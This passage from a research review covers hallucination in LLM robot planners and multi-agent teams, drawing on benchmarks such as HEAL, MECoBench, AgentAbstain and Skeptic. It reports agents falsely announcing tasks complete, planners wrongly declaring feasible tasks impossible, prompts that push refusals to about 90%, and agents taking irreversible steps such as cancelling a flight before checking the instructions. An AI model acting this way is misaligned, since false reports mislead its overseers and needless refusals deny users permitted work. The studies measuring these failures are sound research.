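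Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate under contradiction was 36.0% with its option to reason before answering turned on, and 18.4% with it off. A smaller model's written reasoning shows how this can happen. The model wrote that the list contained no washing machine, but included one anyway on the grounds that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it." When both the soap and the washing machine were missing, models tended to invent only the machine. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to which objects usually appear together in training text.

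Under contradiction in BEHAVIOR, 45.0% of the objects that Llama-3.3-70B named were absent from the scene, which is worse than in VirtualHome, but it named only 13% of the objects known to be missing, which is much better. This is probably because it wrote short plans or none for most of these tasks, so a few invented objects made up a large share of a small total.

### Whether a renamed object is an invented one

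HEAL counts it as a hallucination when the planner writes "bucket" for an object listed as a pail, because later software needs names that match the scene. A goal about "bucket 1" can fail in the same way as a goal about a dishwasher that does not exist. The planners also used names inconsistently. One output placed the "bucket" next to the basin and put the detergent inside the "pail".

Under the definition in this report, most of these cases are not hallucinations, because the observed environment does contain the bucket and the plan only uses the wrong word for it. A table of synonyms would fix that error, but it would not help with a plan that uses a dishwasher when the scene has none. Some of the replacements were not exact synonyms, however. The study's instructions for generating synonyms give "detergent" for soap and "mess hall" for dining room. A planner that keeps "soap" in a scene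 that has only detergent has arguably named something that is absent.

Including renamed objects changes how the models compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest hallucination rate in VirtualHome, 31.0%, comes from renamed objects and is more than twice its rate under contradiction. Leaving out the renamed-object column gives a better measure of how often planners rely on absent things. Naming errors still matter in a team, because two planners that call the same object a bucket and a pail may treat it as two objects.

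Similarly, some models turned a distractor, the warning about the printer, into a formal goal of not touching "printer 1". This counts as a hallucination, but a robot would satisfy the goal whatever it did.

### Plans that name only real objects

A planner with a low hallucination rate can still handle impossible tasks badly. In one HEAL example, the output turned on a shower in place of a missing washing machine. In another, the task was to wax the dust off a vehicle, but the scene had no vehicle. The output instead set goals of removing dust from a bed and a door, which were both in the scene.

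Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the outputs without hallucinations were refusals or empty plans. Under contradiction in VirtualHome, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for Llama-3.3-70B. The remaining outputs used the available objects for some other purpose. When only one object was missing, the shares fell to 20%, 6% and 7%. In that case, a partial plan can be better than an empty one. If only the soap were missing, a robot could still load the clothes. But it should then report the missing soap, and a list of formal goals cannot include such a report.

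Even on unaltered prompts, plans without hallucinations often differed from the reference plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest of the five models the study scored this way. About a third of the goals it wrote were in the reference plan, and it included about 61% of the reference goals. Some of the extra goals may have been harmless, but a plan that contains only real objects can still have many errors.

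### Corrections and images

HEAL also tested whether planners could correct themselves. After the first answer, the researchers sent one of two messages. The general message told the planner that its response was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to try again. The specific message listed the invented objects and said that they were not in the scene.

Both messages reduced hallucination in all four conditions. With distractors, the specific message cut the object hallucination rate from about 26% to between 2% and 4.4%. Hallucination was harder to reduce in contradictory scenes. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 38.5% to 19.4% after the general message and to 17.2% after the specific one, while Gemma-2-9B's fell from 52.6% to about 38% after either message. The difference makes sense because a planner can drop an object, such as a printer, and keep the rest of its plan, but it can only correct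 a contradiction by giving up the task.

These tests covered three small models, so they do not show how well larger models correct themselves. The specific message also depends on a program that can already identify the invented objects, and that program could reject the plan without prompting the planner to find the error.

Adding images helped a little. In VirtualHome tasks with distractors, three small vision-language models received the scene as an image, as text or as both. Google's Gemma-3-12B named 37% of the absent objects with only the image, 33% with only the text and 24% with both. The order was the same for the other two models. A second description can help the planner detect that an object is absent, but only if the two descriptions do not share the same mistake. The experiment did not include images of contradictory scenes, where the problem was worst.

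### Newer models and orders that should not be carried out

Tests from 2026 cover more kinds of unsuitable orders. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a method for deciding when a robot should act, distinguishes two kinds that HEAL's categories partly mix. An infeasible order needs an object, location or capability that the robot lacks, and the robot should refuse it. An ambiguous order has several acceptable readings that lead to different actions, and the robot should ask which one the user meant.

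The largest of these tests on robot scenes suggests that newer models are no more cautious by default. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 orders that a robot should not simply carry out. Some referred to an absent object, such as a rubber duck. Others could have referred to several objects, were physically impossible, contradicted themselves or required a sense of smell. A language model judged whether each response was a plan to act or an abstention, meaning a refusal, a question or an alternative to the requested task. The table gives the percentage of abstentions.

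| Model | All orders | Absent object | Several matching objects | Contradictory order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 75.2 | 6.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 59.4 | 2.4 | 26.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 47.7 | 3.8 | 28.6 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 1.9 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2 | 23.2 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which HEAL had already tested in 2025, did better than the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google built for planning robot actions, did worse than Google's general-purpose model. Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, and more reasoning again did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of orders without extra reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting.

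When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, its most common error was to pick one of several possible targets without asking (964 cases). In another 702 cases, it treated an uncertain target as confirmed by the image, and in 430 it invented a target. Some of the 964 choices may be acceptable. If a user says "move the wooden block" and there are several, any block might do. But the robot can't confirm this without asking, and guessing between medicine bottles could cause harm.

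The default prompt explains part of these results. It told the model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task and did not mention that the model could decline. Yeke and colleagues then added instructions that described abstention as a valid response and listed the situations that call for it. On a sample of 1,000 orders, Gemini Robotics-ER's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. This suggests the models could detect many of the problems but went ahead unless the prompt told them to abstain.

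However, none of the orders in the benchmark was suitable for action, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The results therefore cannot show how many good orders the cautious prompt would block. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) reports wrong refusals in two of the 12 lowest-scoring plans from its best configuration, where the planner had declared a feasible order impossible.

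Pairing each impossible task with a possible one measures two errors at once: attempting impossible tasks and refusing possible ones. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 such pairs for software agents, which work with files and bookings instead of robots. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, and the agent scores only if it acts on the possible one and abstains on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models stayed below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem too late. For example, they cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A robot that cuts a cable before checking for a replacement would make the same mistake.

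Models also detect some kinds of impossibility more reliably than others. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handled contradictions stated in the instructions far better than missing information, which they often made up. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), models usually had to work out the impossibility from the rules of the task. Four models, some of them older, recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes and almost never gave up on solvable ones.

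A prompt has less effect on vision-language-action models, which output motion directly. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight of these models orders that did not fit the scene, such as orders to move an absent object. The models completed the original task less often than with valid orders, but in many failed runs the arm still approached the original target and followed much the same path as in a normal run. Telling the models to check the order first did not consistently change this, and it made some of them worse at valid tasks. A low success rate on impossible tasks is therefore weak evidence that a robot will refuse them.

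### Lists of permitted objects and skills

Grounding methods try to prevent these errors or make them harmless. The simplest method restricts what the planner can write. Software lists the robot's skills and the objects it has perceived. The planner chooses a skill and an object from these lists, and the software rejects any other word. In *CausGround* (2026), for instance, planners in VirtualHome choose from 45 action templates, such as walk, grab and open, and fill in objects from a fixed vocabulary.

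If the vocabulary contains only objects in the current scene, this method removes invented objects almost by definition. In the kitchen from the earlier example, the planner could not output "open dishwasher 1". But it may choose the drawer or the cabinet instead, because the method doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong object from the list. The method also inherits every perception error, such as a cabinet that the detector has labelled a dishwasher.

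Listing every object in the prompt creates difficulties in a large building, which may hold more than a thousand. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list in a database instead. The language model searches the database for objects relevant to the order and translates the order into formal goals. A conventional planning program then finds the actions, using rules that state what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For example, if the rules require an open door, the program cannot have the robot take a shirt out of a closed washing machine.

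With GPT-4o as the language model, OntoPlan completed 89% of 150 simulated tasks. Two earlier systems that used the same model and the same set of skills, SayPlan and DELTA, completed 27% and 13%. Nam and colleagues filled the database from the benchmark's own annotations and assumed it was complete, so the result does not cover perception errors. The conventional program also cannot check whether a goal is the one the user wanted. If the language model mistakenly sets the goal of turning on the shower, the program will find a valid way to do it. OntoPlan can ask about an ambiguous order or report that an object is missing, but the researchers tested each ability on only ten tasks.

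### Scoring actions by feasibility

A list shows what a robot can do in general, but not what is likely to work now. SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to combine the two. At each step, a language model estimates how useful each skill on a list would be for the order. A separate learned model estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product,

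$$\text{score}(a) = P(a \text{ is a useful next step}) \times P(a \text{ succeeds from here}),$$

and then repeats the calculation.

Suppose a robot is told to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the kitchen has no dishwasher. "Open the dishwasher" might score 0.6 for usefulness and almost zero for success, so the product is close to zero. "Open the drawer" might score 0.2 and 0.9, which gives 0.18. If "stop" scores 0.1 and 1, which gives 0.1, the robot opens the drawer. The method has prevented a hallucination but caused the robot to misread the instruction, as in the shower example. Multiplying the scores ranks the available actions but does not show whether the best one is good enough.

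The success estimate can also be wrong, particularly in scenes unlike those in its training data. Because it covers one skill at a time, it does not show when an action that is easy now will block a later step.

### Feedback after each action

Feedback on the result of each action can catch errors that lists and scores miss. In the terms of the previous section, it raises the chance of repair, $r$.

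Current models make good use of extra attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on 12 benchmarks, after the model had studied any available demonstrations. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks that require precise movements, allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled the success rate, to 81.9%. The model noticed failed actions and changed its approach, but it often struggled to verify that a task had succeeded, and more attempts do not help when a planner wrongly concludes that it has finished. It also often struggled to identify which condition was still unmet and to find the cause of a failure, and it could not reliably recover from irreversible failures.

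A planner can also make the opposite error and conclude that a feasible task is impossible. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this error in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that writes and revises programs for a simulated robot. In one run, the gripper closed on air beside a drawer handle. The control software correctly reported that the gripper had closed, and the drawer then failed to open. The model concluded that something was blocking the drawer, and it applied the same conclusion to another task with that drawer.

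Sun and colleagues replaced the bare report with a log of physical evidence. For each grasp, the log gives the opening of the jaws, the surfaces that the depth camera detected between them, and a diagnosis such as "no object between the pads". It labels the jaw opening and the surfaces as measurements and the diagnosis as an inference. With this log, the model attributed the drawer failure to its own grasp, changed how the gripper met the handle and completed the task.

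Of 60 tasks, the model wrongly judged an average of 8.5 impossible, down from 19.5. On a larger set of 80, the success rate rose from 63.4% to 78.3%. The log may not be the only cause of this improvement, because the system also became stricter about which lessons it stored for later tasks.

Better feedback helped more than telling the model to think again. On seven tasks that the original system always failed, the researchers rewrote or removed the model's claims that the tasks were impossible and required it to try three different strategies. It succeeded in 9 of 350 trials. It succeeded in 342 when given strategies written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller model could carry out a good strategy but rarely found one while it kept the same mistaken explanation.

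Feedback also has no effect if the planner does not look at it. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents could inspect the state of the world at any time, but they changed it far more often than they inspected it. An action that broke the rules ended the run. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but no configuration solved more than 40% when it acted step by step. The closed loop did not make the tasks harder, because the agents could have planned everything first and then carried out the plan.

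None of these forms of feedback corrects a misread instruction. If the robot turns on the shower, an accurate report will only confirm that the shower is on.

### Training on impossible tasks

The methods so far try to limit the effects of the planner's errors without changing its tendency to make them. Another approach is to train the planner on examples in which the right output is a refusal. *EmbodiedAgent* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a central planner that directs a team of different kinds of robots. Its dataset, MultiPlan+, has more than 18,000 entries from over 3,400 tasks in 100 settings, such as homes, offices and streets. Each entry describes the robots, their skills, the objects and the steps so far, and gives the correct next output.

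That output is either a robot skill, a signal that the task is complete or one of four error signals:

- No robot in the team has the basic ability that the task requires, such as moving around.
- The robots' registered skills do not include one that the task needs.
- The load is too heavy for the robot.
- An essential object is absent, as when a user asks for a blue marker and there is none on the table.

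At each step, the software checks whether the planner has chosen a valid skill and then carries it out. An error signal or a failed action ends the run, so this version cannot try again.

Wan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset and tested it on 32 new tasks. Their overall score is the average of a score for how well the steps match a reference plan and a grade from a language model. The trained planner scored 71.9 out of 100, against 30.0 for the same model without the training and 63.4 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. GPT-4o scored 20.1, but this comparison is weak because GPT-4o had to write the whole plan at once, and 30 of its 32 plans filled in the details of a skill incorrectly, which may reflect unfamiliarity with the format. The researchers also demonstrated a robot arm and a robot dog cleaning up spilled coffee together, but did not measure a success rate.

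The results provide little evidence about impossible tasks, because only two of the 32 test tasks were impossible and the study does not report them separately. The closest measure of hallucination is the number of plans that refer to a robot, skill, object or position outside the given lists. This number rose from one before training to three afterwards. The increase could be chance, but it does not support the claim that the training reduced hallucination. Other errors became much rarer. The number of plans with position errors fell from 23 to 5, and the number with impractical or infeasible planning fell from 16 to 1.

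A convincing test would need many more impossible tasks, each paired with a possible version. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes one way to produce them for software agents. Researchers run several agents on a solvable task, identify the tools that every successful run used, and remove those tools. The same could be done with robot skills, but the tasks would still need checking because they might be solvable in a way that no run tried.

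This kind of training also covers only the refusals in the dataset, and none of the four error signals covers ambiguous orders. If a user asks for a marker and there are three on the table, no essential object is missing and no robot lacks a skill, so the planner has to choose a marker. It also needs to be able to ask the user which one, and to judge when it is uncertain enough to ask.

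## Experiments with simulated robot teams: false beliefs passed between agents

A planner in a team receives reports from other agents, often about rooms it cannot see, so it usually cannot check them. In simulated households, agents rarely announced that a task was finished when it was not, but the team failed in every run where one did. Agents that had correct beliefs but got in each other's way probably harmed team performance more overall than these false announcements did.

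### Household tasks for one to five agents

The most detailed evidence comes from MECoBench, the simulated household benchmark by Liu and colleagues. In each of its 96 tasks, such as setting a dinner table, agents must find two to seven objects and put them in the right place. Each task has a parallel version, in which every agent can enter every room, and a sequential version, in which two agents can each enter only some rooms and so have to meet and hand objects over.

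At every step, an agent receives camera views in four directions, its own notes, recent messages and the task. By default, the task description lists possible locations for each object, and the agents broadcast messages before they act. A parallel task allows 60 steps in total, divided among the agents, so a single agent gets all 60 and each member of a team of five gets 12. Sequential tasks allow 80 steps.

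Liu and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for seven of them.

| Model | One agent, parallel | Two agents, parallel | Two agents, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 91.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2 | 77.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4 | 93.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3 | 80.2 | 36.5 |
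| InternVL3.5-241B | 83.3 | 71.9 | 3.1 |

Models that did well alone generally did well in pairs too. One exception was InternVL3.5-241B, which did worse with a partner on parallel tasks and almost never completed a sequential one.

With Qwen3-VL-32B, success on parallel tasks rose from 58.3% for one agent to 84.4% for four, then fell to 74.0% for five. The fixed step budget may explain part of this fall, since 12 steps leave an agent little time to cross the flat and carry something back.

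Cutting off messages would prevent one agent from misleading another, but it would do far more harm than good. Gemma 4 31B completed only 18% of sequential tasks in the isolated mode, where agents could not communicate, compared with 82% when agents broadcast messages, 81% when they held discussions, and 85% when a leader assigned the actions. On parallel tasks, it completed 72% in the isolated mode and 80% to 87% in the other modes. Without messages, Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate fell from 58.3% with one agent to 46.9% with four.

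### How one false report stops a team

Liu and colleagues give an example of a false completion report. The agents had to put several items on the bathroom counter, and one agent announced that all the items were there and that "the task is complete". At least one item must have been missing, because the simulator ends a run as soon as the task is complete, and this run continued. All the agents then waited until they ran out of steps.

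The design of the control loop helps explain how one message can do this. The false belief begins in the sender's reasoning or notes. Once the sender broadcasts it, it enters every teammate's prompt before they choose their next actions. The teammates are also instructed to update their notes with "reliable messages" from other agents, but are given no way to establish which messages are reliable. An agent that accepts the report has no reason to move and check the counter, so its camera view stays the same and provides no evidence against the report.

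In the earlier model of repairable errors, a false completion report reduces the chance of repair to almost zero for the whole team at once, because the agents stop the work that would produce new evidence. They may already have had evidence against the report, since their prompt has a field for current progress on the task. If that field was accurate, they gave more weight to a teammate's report than to the recorded progress.

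A false report about a single object does less damage. In another run, an agent said that it had found the wineglass, but it picked up a dish bowl and put it on the kitchen table. Two teammates read that the wineglass was being handled and turned to the plate and the water glass. The team kept working, but nobody looked for the real wineglass again, and the task failed with one object missing. Only the first agent had made a perceptual error, and its teammates would have had to inspect the table to discover it.

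One remedy is to send the leader the workers' camera views along with their written reports. When Liu and colleagues did this, Gemma 4 31B completed more tasks and Qwen3-VL-32B completed fewer. They suggest that only a model with good vision can use the extra images. They counted false completion reports only in broadcast runs, so the count does not show whether a leader with images catches more false reports.

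### How much damage false reports do

False completion reports occurred in 1.0% of parallel runs and 1.5% of sequential runs. Liu and colleagues write that these reports caused success to drop by 73.7% and 40.9%, respectively, which their appendix shows are percentage points. No run with a false completion report succeeded, compared with 73.7% of the other parallel runs and 40.9% of the other sequential runs. The drop is smaller for sequential tasks only because teams complete fewer of them even without false reports.

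The comparison is observational, because Liu and colleagues compared the runs in which a false report happened to occur with all the rest, across every model and team size, instead of inserting false reports into some runs. Weaker models may both fail more often and send more false reports. A run that goes badly also lasts longer, which leaves more time for a false report. The result is also partly built into the set-up, because a team that waits until the end of an unfinished task fails by definition. A controlled test would copy a run just before the false message and continue it twice, once with the message and once without.

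The false reports were also few. Another analysis of the broadcast runs covers 2,097 parallel and 1,218 sequential cases. If the count of false reports covers roughly the same runs, there were about 20 for each type of task. Even if those runs would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, the reports lowered overall success by only about 0.7 points on parallel tasks and 0.6 points on sequential ones. For a household, though, a rare failure that stops all the robots and is reported as a success may be worse than a common one that someone notices.

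In the same study, agents sometimes corrected themselves or each other, as in "I see you're holding milk, but we need the juice." Liu and colleagues compared runs with similar numbers of wrong grabs, in which an agent picks up an object the task does not need, and found that corrections were associated with a success rate 2.4 points higher on parallel tasks and 11.8 points higher on sequential ones. The raw comparison for parallel tasks is misleading, because runs with a correction succeeded less often than runs without one (67.3% against 74.1%) but also had more than twice as many wrong grabs. The study did not make a similar adjustment for false completion reports.

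### False locations shared by the whole team

Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test of false information. They added 30% false locations to the list that the agents receive at the start, then reran the parallel tasks with one and two agents. This shows how well a team copes with false information given to all its members. It does not test hallucination, because a planner that follows a false list is faithful to its input.

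| Model | One agent: success without and with false locations | Loss | Two agents: success without and with false locations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6%, 76.0% | 14.6 points | 91.7%, 82.3% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3%, 54.2% | 4.2 points | 75.0%, 69.8% | 5.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.4%, 78.1% | 7.3 points | 88.5%, 81.3% | 7.3 points |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two agents did better than one whether or not the list contained false locations, which is a good reason to use two. They also conclude that collaboration makes planners more robust to false information, because adding a second agent brought the largest relative gain in success when the list contained false locations. For Qwen3-VL-32B, however, the gain was almost the same with false locations (28.8%) as without them (28.6%). A team is more robust only if false information reduces its success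 less than it reduces a single agent's, and that was true only of GPT-5-mini. With false locations in the list, GPT-5-mini completed about 14 fewer of the 96 tasks alone and nine fewer as a pair. Qwen3-VL-32B completed four fewer alone and five fewer as a pair, and Qwen3.5-9B completed seven fewer either way.

The result for the two Qwen models also depends on which baseline is right. In the study's main results, their two-agent teams had higher success rates without false locations, 80.2% and 93.8%. If those are the right baselines, the teams lost 10.4 and 12.5 percentage points, considerably more than the single agents did.

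The runs with false locations also allowed 80 steps in total. The single-agent results without false locations are identical to those of the main test, which allowed 60. The extra steps gave agents time to search the wrong places and still finish, so the table probably understates how much false information harmed the performance of both single agents and pairs.

A second agent would be expected to add little robustness, because both agents started with the same false list and neither could correct the other from memory. The second agent helped mainly by searching more places. The false entries were added to the list, so the true locations were still on it. Removing all the locations did far more damage. GPT-5-mini pairs completed 34.4% of tasks with no locations listed, compared with 82.3% with a partly false list.

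Errors in perception are a harsher test because they can replace the truth instead of adding to it. In *PARTNR*, Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated robot and a simulated human partner, both directed by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, in household tasks. The pairs completed 57% of tasks when each agent's record of the house came from the simulator. With records from perception software, they completed 30% and took almost twice as many steps. The software sometimes recorded shelves as tables or placed a table in the wrong room, and the planners struggled to correct such errors. The planners could name only objects in their record, which greatly reduced hallucination, so most of the extra failures probably began in the record. The study did not run a single agent with the same perception software, so it cannot show whether having a partner made these errors more or less harmful.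 Llama 3.1 is now an old model, and a current one might recover more often.

### Correct beliefs and wasted work

Many team failures happen without a false belief. In one MECoBench run, two agents announced in the same round that they had found the wine on the coffee table and would take it. The wine was there, and both agents meant to move it to the right room. When both tried to grab it, the simulator picked one at random and the other lost its turn. This duplicate grab was a failure of coordination, and a check for invented objects would find nothing wrong with either agent's message or action.

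Duplicate grabs became common as teams grew. With five agents running Qwen3-VL-32B, they occurred in 57.4% of runs. In teams of two, the highest rate for any model was 21.9%, for InternVL3.5-241B, which partly explains why that model did worse with a partner. A lost turn also takes up more of an agent's allotted turns in a larger team, one-twelfth in a team of five compared with one-thirtieth in a pair.

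Across all models, a duplicate grab occurred in 22.9% of parallel runs. Those runs succeeded 71.4% of the time, 9 percentage points below runs without a duplicate grab. If the grabs caused the whole difference, they lowered overall success by about 2 points, roughly three times as much as false completion reports did. This comparison is also observational, and it is only approximate because the two sets of figures cannot cover exactly the same runs. The duplicate-grab figures imply an overall success rate of about 78%, and the false-report figures imply about 73%.

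More discussion can keep agents from grabbing the same object, but it doesn't necessarily make the team more successful. When agents running Gemma 4 31B discussed their plans in turn, conflicting actions fell from 1.9% of all actions to 0.1%, but success on parallel tasks was slightly lower than with broadcast.

Agents can also repeat work because they know too little about each other. In PARTNR, the two agents could not send messages, so neither could mislead the other in words. They completed 73% of tasks, the same share as a single agent, but took 3,295 simulation steps compared with the single agent's 2,519. A central planner directing both agents took 2,298. Chang and colleagues found that extraneous effort, the share of an agent's successful actions that did not advance the task, rose by 300% when the agents planned separately, as they moved irrelevant objects or repeated what their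 partner had already done. This figure is an average over whole runs and does not separate misunderstanding from ignorance. Human pairs also showed more extraneous effort than a person working alone, 15% compared with 9%, but they finished sooner.

Duplicate work also occurred in much larger spaces. In *CREW-Wildfire*, Hyun, Waytowich and Chen (2025) tested four ways of organising teams that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and had up to 15 members, including firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. On a large map with 75 marked trees to cut, the best system, which passed leadership from agent to agent, cut an average of 72. Two systems without a leader averaged 58 and 50, partly because several agents went to the same tree. A leader did not always prevent duplicate work. One system with a central planner averaged only 56, and in a harder task the leader of the best system ordered several agents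 to cut the same tree instead of dividing up the work on a firebreak.

A team can have the right answer and fail to act on it. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that each see only part of a problem, describes five agents looking for a time to meet. Their list included a slot that suited everyone. Four agents voted yes, and the fifth repeated the time without voting. The leader continued to treat the slot as undecided, and the team finished without scheduling a meeting. When the software required each agent to vote in a fixed format, the team agreed on the same slot by the third round.

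### Wrong beliefs about a partner

An agent also needs beliefs about what its partner knows and plans to do, and these can be wrong even when its beliefs about the room are accurate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built CoBel-World, a system that writes these beliefs down. It records what an agent believes about the world, such as that an apple is in the bedroom, and what the agent thinks its partner believes. The agent updates both records from what it sees and reads, then predicts its partner's next move. It sends a message only if it expects a conflict or finds that its partner lacks useful information.

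Wang and colleagues publish four extracts from failed runs with two agents, Alice and Bob:

- Alice wrote that it had explored part of the office, would explore the rest and would then carry objects to the bed. The system concluded that Alice believed the bed was in the office. The message had mentioned both but had not placed one in the other.
- Bob's planner predicted that Alice would go to the kitchen, because food is usually there.
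- Alice's planner noted that Bob was last seen in the office, and then chose to go to the office too.
- Bob told Alice that it planned to put a loaf of bread into an orange.

They attribute these failures mainly to hallucination, but the four are quite different. The first is clearly a false belief about a partner, since nothing in the message supports it. The third is a poor decision based on a correct belief. The fourth names only real objects but treats an orange as a container.

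The second example is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues count it as an error because the simulator places objects at random. Elsewhere, they say the same environment puts objects in plausible places, which would make the kitchen a sensible guess. A guess becomes a hallucination when the system stores it as a fact about the partner and plans around it. The study presents these extracts as illustrations and does not report how often each kind of failure occurred.

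Keeping track of a partner's beliefs still helped on average. With GPT-4o, pairs needed 52 steps to finish a household task with the full system and 68 without the part that updates and predicts beliefs. The full system also communicated with 64% to 79% fewer tokens than the earlier system that used the fewest. Sending fewer messages may let mistakes persist, however. If Bob's planner works from the false belief that Alice already knows where the apple is, it has no reason to send the message that would reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest adding automatic checks of the stored beliefs but did not test any.

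### Old reports and new observations

A report that was accurate when sent can be wrong by the time another agent uses it. The receiver then has to choose between the report and what it observes itself. Chu and colleagues give a detailed example from another of their tasks, a grid world in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and deliver them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the squares around it.

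One agent reported that a warehouse had room for four units of sand. A teammate arrived two rounds later with exactly four units, but its own display correctly showed room for wood and stone and none for sand. The teammate noticed the contradiction, blamed it on "a sync lag", and tried to unload anyway because it trusted "the team's verified report". The attempt failed. The records do not show where the error in the report came from.

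In another run, the same kind of message helped. An agent reported a warehouse on the far side of the map that its teammate could not see. The teammate walked there, checked on arrival that the warehouse had room for sand, and unloaded four units. In both runs, the agent receiving the message acted on a report about a distant place, which it had to do to cooperate. The runs differed in whether that agent's final decision followed the newer observation.

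Hyun and colleagues describe a similar failure in teams that fight wildfires. When a fire crossed the line that a team had chosen to defend, the agents often reaffirmed their earlier plan and continued on the same routes, and the fire destroyed many of the agents. In the task of containing a fire without water, all four systems scored worse than a team that did nothing, because the score subtracts points for lost agents. It is unclear how much of this came from a false belief that the line still held, since the agents may have known that it had fallen and failed to produce a new plan.

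These studies cannot show what share of team failures comes from false beliefs, because of how they chose and labelled their cases. Chu and colleagues took the lowest-scoring 30% of runs for each model and setting, drew 40 at random for each kind of task, and labelled each by hand with one main cause. In the grid world, the causes were low efficiency (19 runs), too little exploration (11), poor navigation (8) and a mixture (2). None of these labels refers to false beliefs, so an agent that carried sand to a full warehouse might count as inefficient. Some of the runs also came from settings in which the agents could not communicate, so false messages cannot have caused those failures.

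Hyun and colleagues ran 410 trials and illustrate failures with examples, but do not say how they chose the examples. The four systems scored between 0.07 and 0.18 out of 1 for sharing observations. This score is the average result on tasks that the designers thought would require sharing. On several of those tasks every system scored zero, so the low scores may reflect the tasks' difficulty more than a tendency not to share.

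### Partners that notice mistakes

The PARTNR study also paired the robot with real people, in tests with 129 participants, and these pairs completed 91% to 92% of tasks. Chang and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to adapt to the model's mistakes, which the simulated partner could not do. The division of work also explains part of the result. With a simulated partner, the robot carried out about 60% of the subtasks in successful runs, compared with only 16% to 26% with a person, so people had fewer of the robot's errors to deal with.

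People also took longer with the robot than without it, because of its mistakes and slowness. A person working alone needed 3,047 steps on average, and two people together needed 2,370. A person with the robot needed 4,268 steps when it ran the large model and 3,443 when it ran a smaller, faster model that the researchers had trained on successful runs.

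## Experiments with text agents: when interaction corrects errors and when it spreads them

In the household simulations, messages carried both corrections and false reports, but movement, vision and step limits also affected the results. Text-only experiments remove these influences, so researchers can score every message and see whether errors become rarer or more common as the agents interact. In most of these experiments, "hallucination" means a false or unsupported claim, as it does for chatbots, because the agents have no scene to observe.

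Three studies measure different quantities and report amplification factors that seem to contradict one another. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports that hallucination fell by more than a third as three agents revised an answer in turn. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports that it grew by a third in a network of six agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator.

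| Study | How the agents interact | What the factor measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Two or three agents revise an answer in turn (500 chains) | The last agent's hallucination score, divided by the first agent's | 0.84 with two agents, 0.64 with three |
| Jamshidi | Six agents read one another's answers for five rounds (1,317 questions) | The hallucination rate in the last round, divided by the rate in the first | 1.34 with planted false claims, 0.94 to 1.00 without |
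| Kim and colleagues | Teams use software tools on six benchmarks (260 configurations) | Extra work from coordination failures, estimated from records of the runs | 17.2 for independent teams, 4.4 for centralized ones |

### Three agents revise an answer

Each chain in *Hallucination Cascade* began with a prompt on one of ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines or the Roman Empire. The first agent answered the prompt. Each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers and wrote a new version.

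Software split every answer into single factual claims. One part of the scoring measured how closely each claim matched a list of reference facts and how much it resembled known kinds of error. In the other part, a language model judged whether the claim had support. The hallucination score combines both parts on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them over the answer. Even a claim that matches a reference fact exactly gets a small penalty, because the measure of resemblance to known errors never reaches zero. A score of 0.272 therefore does not mean that 27.2% of the claims were false.

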